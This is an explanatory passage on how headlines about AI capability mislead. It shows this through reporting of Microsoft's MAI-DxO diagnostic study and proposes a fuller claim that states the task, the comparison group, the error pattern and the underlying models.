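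People could do even better with accurate labels. If they accepted only the ten right suggestions and solved 26% of the other puzzles themselves, they would get 63% right overall (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.26). Exaggerated confidence also stops helping once people know more than the system, and they would have no warning when that happened.

### Rewriting a headline about diagnosis

Most people first learn what an AI system can do from a published claim, and the writer can add information to that claim without changing the system. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft announced a study in the journal Science of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its ideas as results arrive.

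Microsoft's own title was *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Revell (2026) specified generalist doctors in the Fox Business headline *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. That page's title tag, which search engines often display, was "Microsoft AI tool diagnoses complex cases twice as well as doctors". Another outlet published *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

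The multiple depends on which result a writer divides by which. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these main results:

| Cases | Doctors' resources | MAI-DxO | Doctors | MAI-DxO's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | Textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 304 complex cases | No references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
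| More typical emergency cases | Not specified | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

None of these multiples would apply to illnesses that doctors usually recognise. If doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly, no system can be twice as accurate.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version of this work in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that its headline comparison, 85.5% for the AI against 20% for doctors, involved only 21 generalist physicians, who could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The 2026 results partly address this objection. Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, a large effect for a condition that a headline can easily leave out.

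A fuller version of the claim might read:

In a study published in October 2026, Microsoft's MAI-DxO gave the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for general physicians working alone with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it was still wrong one time in five, while physicians were wrong about half the time. The study did not compare it with specialists or test it on real patients. MAI-DxO performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

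| What the new version adds | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Task: very hard cases, with a separate result for typical ones | The system is twice as good as doctors at diagnosing everyday illness |
| Conditions: simulated cases | It has already improved the health of real patients |
| Comparison group: general physicians working alone with references | It beats specialists, medical teams or doctors in general |
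| Error pattern: wrong in 17% of hard cases and 20% of typical ones | It is almost never wrong, or is safe to leave unchecked on easier cases |
| Date and models | The result applies to any chatbot, or to next year's version |

The comparison group matters because specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The underlying models matter because, according to the same article, much of the improvement came from stronger ones, and Microsoft's coordination added to it. A newer model could make the 83% out of date even if the name MAI-DxO stayed the same.

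The least obvious thing to add to a description of capability is the pattern of errors. Doctors scored 11 points higher on the typical cases than on the hard ones, but MAI-DxO scored three points lower. Someone who judged it by what doctors find hard would have expected it to score well above 83% on typical cases. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases may differ in other ways. A doctor deciding whether to use the system would also want to know what its wrong diagnoses had in common, how often they missed something dangerous and whether the system had expressed doubt.

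An average score also leaves out reliability. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured how far scores fell when models had to succeed consistently across small variations of a task. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83% to 40%. An equivalent test of a diagnostic system would describe each patient in ten slightly different ways and report how often the system got all ten right.

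A headline can't include all of this, but "AI beats lone generalists on hard simulated cases, 83% to 36%" is about as short as the original and prevents several of the misreadings. Researchers could test whether it helps by showing each headline to different readers and asking what share of typical emergency cases the system would diagnose correctly. The more informative headline would be the one whose readers gave estimates closer to 80%.
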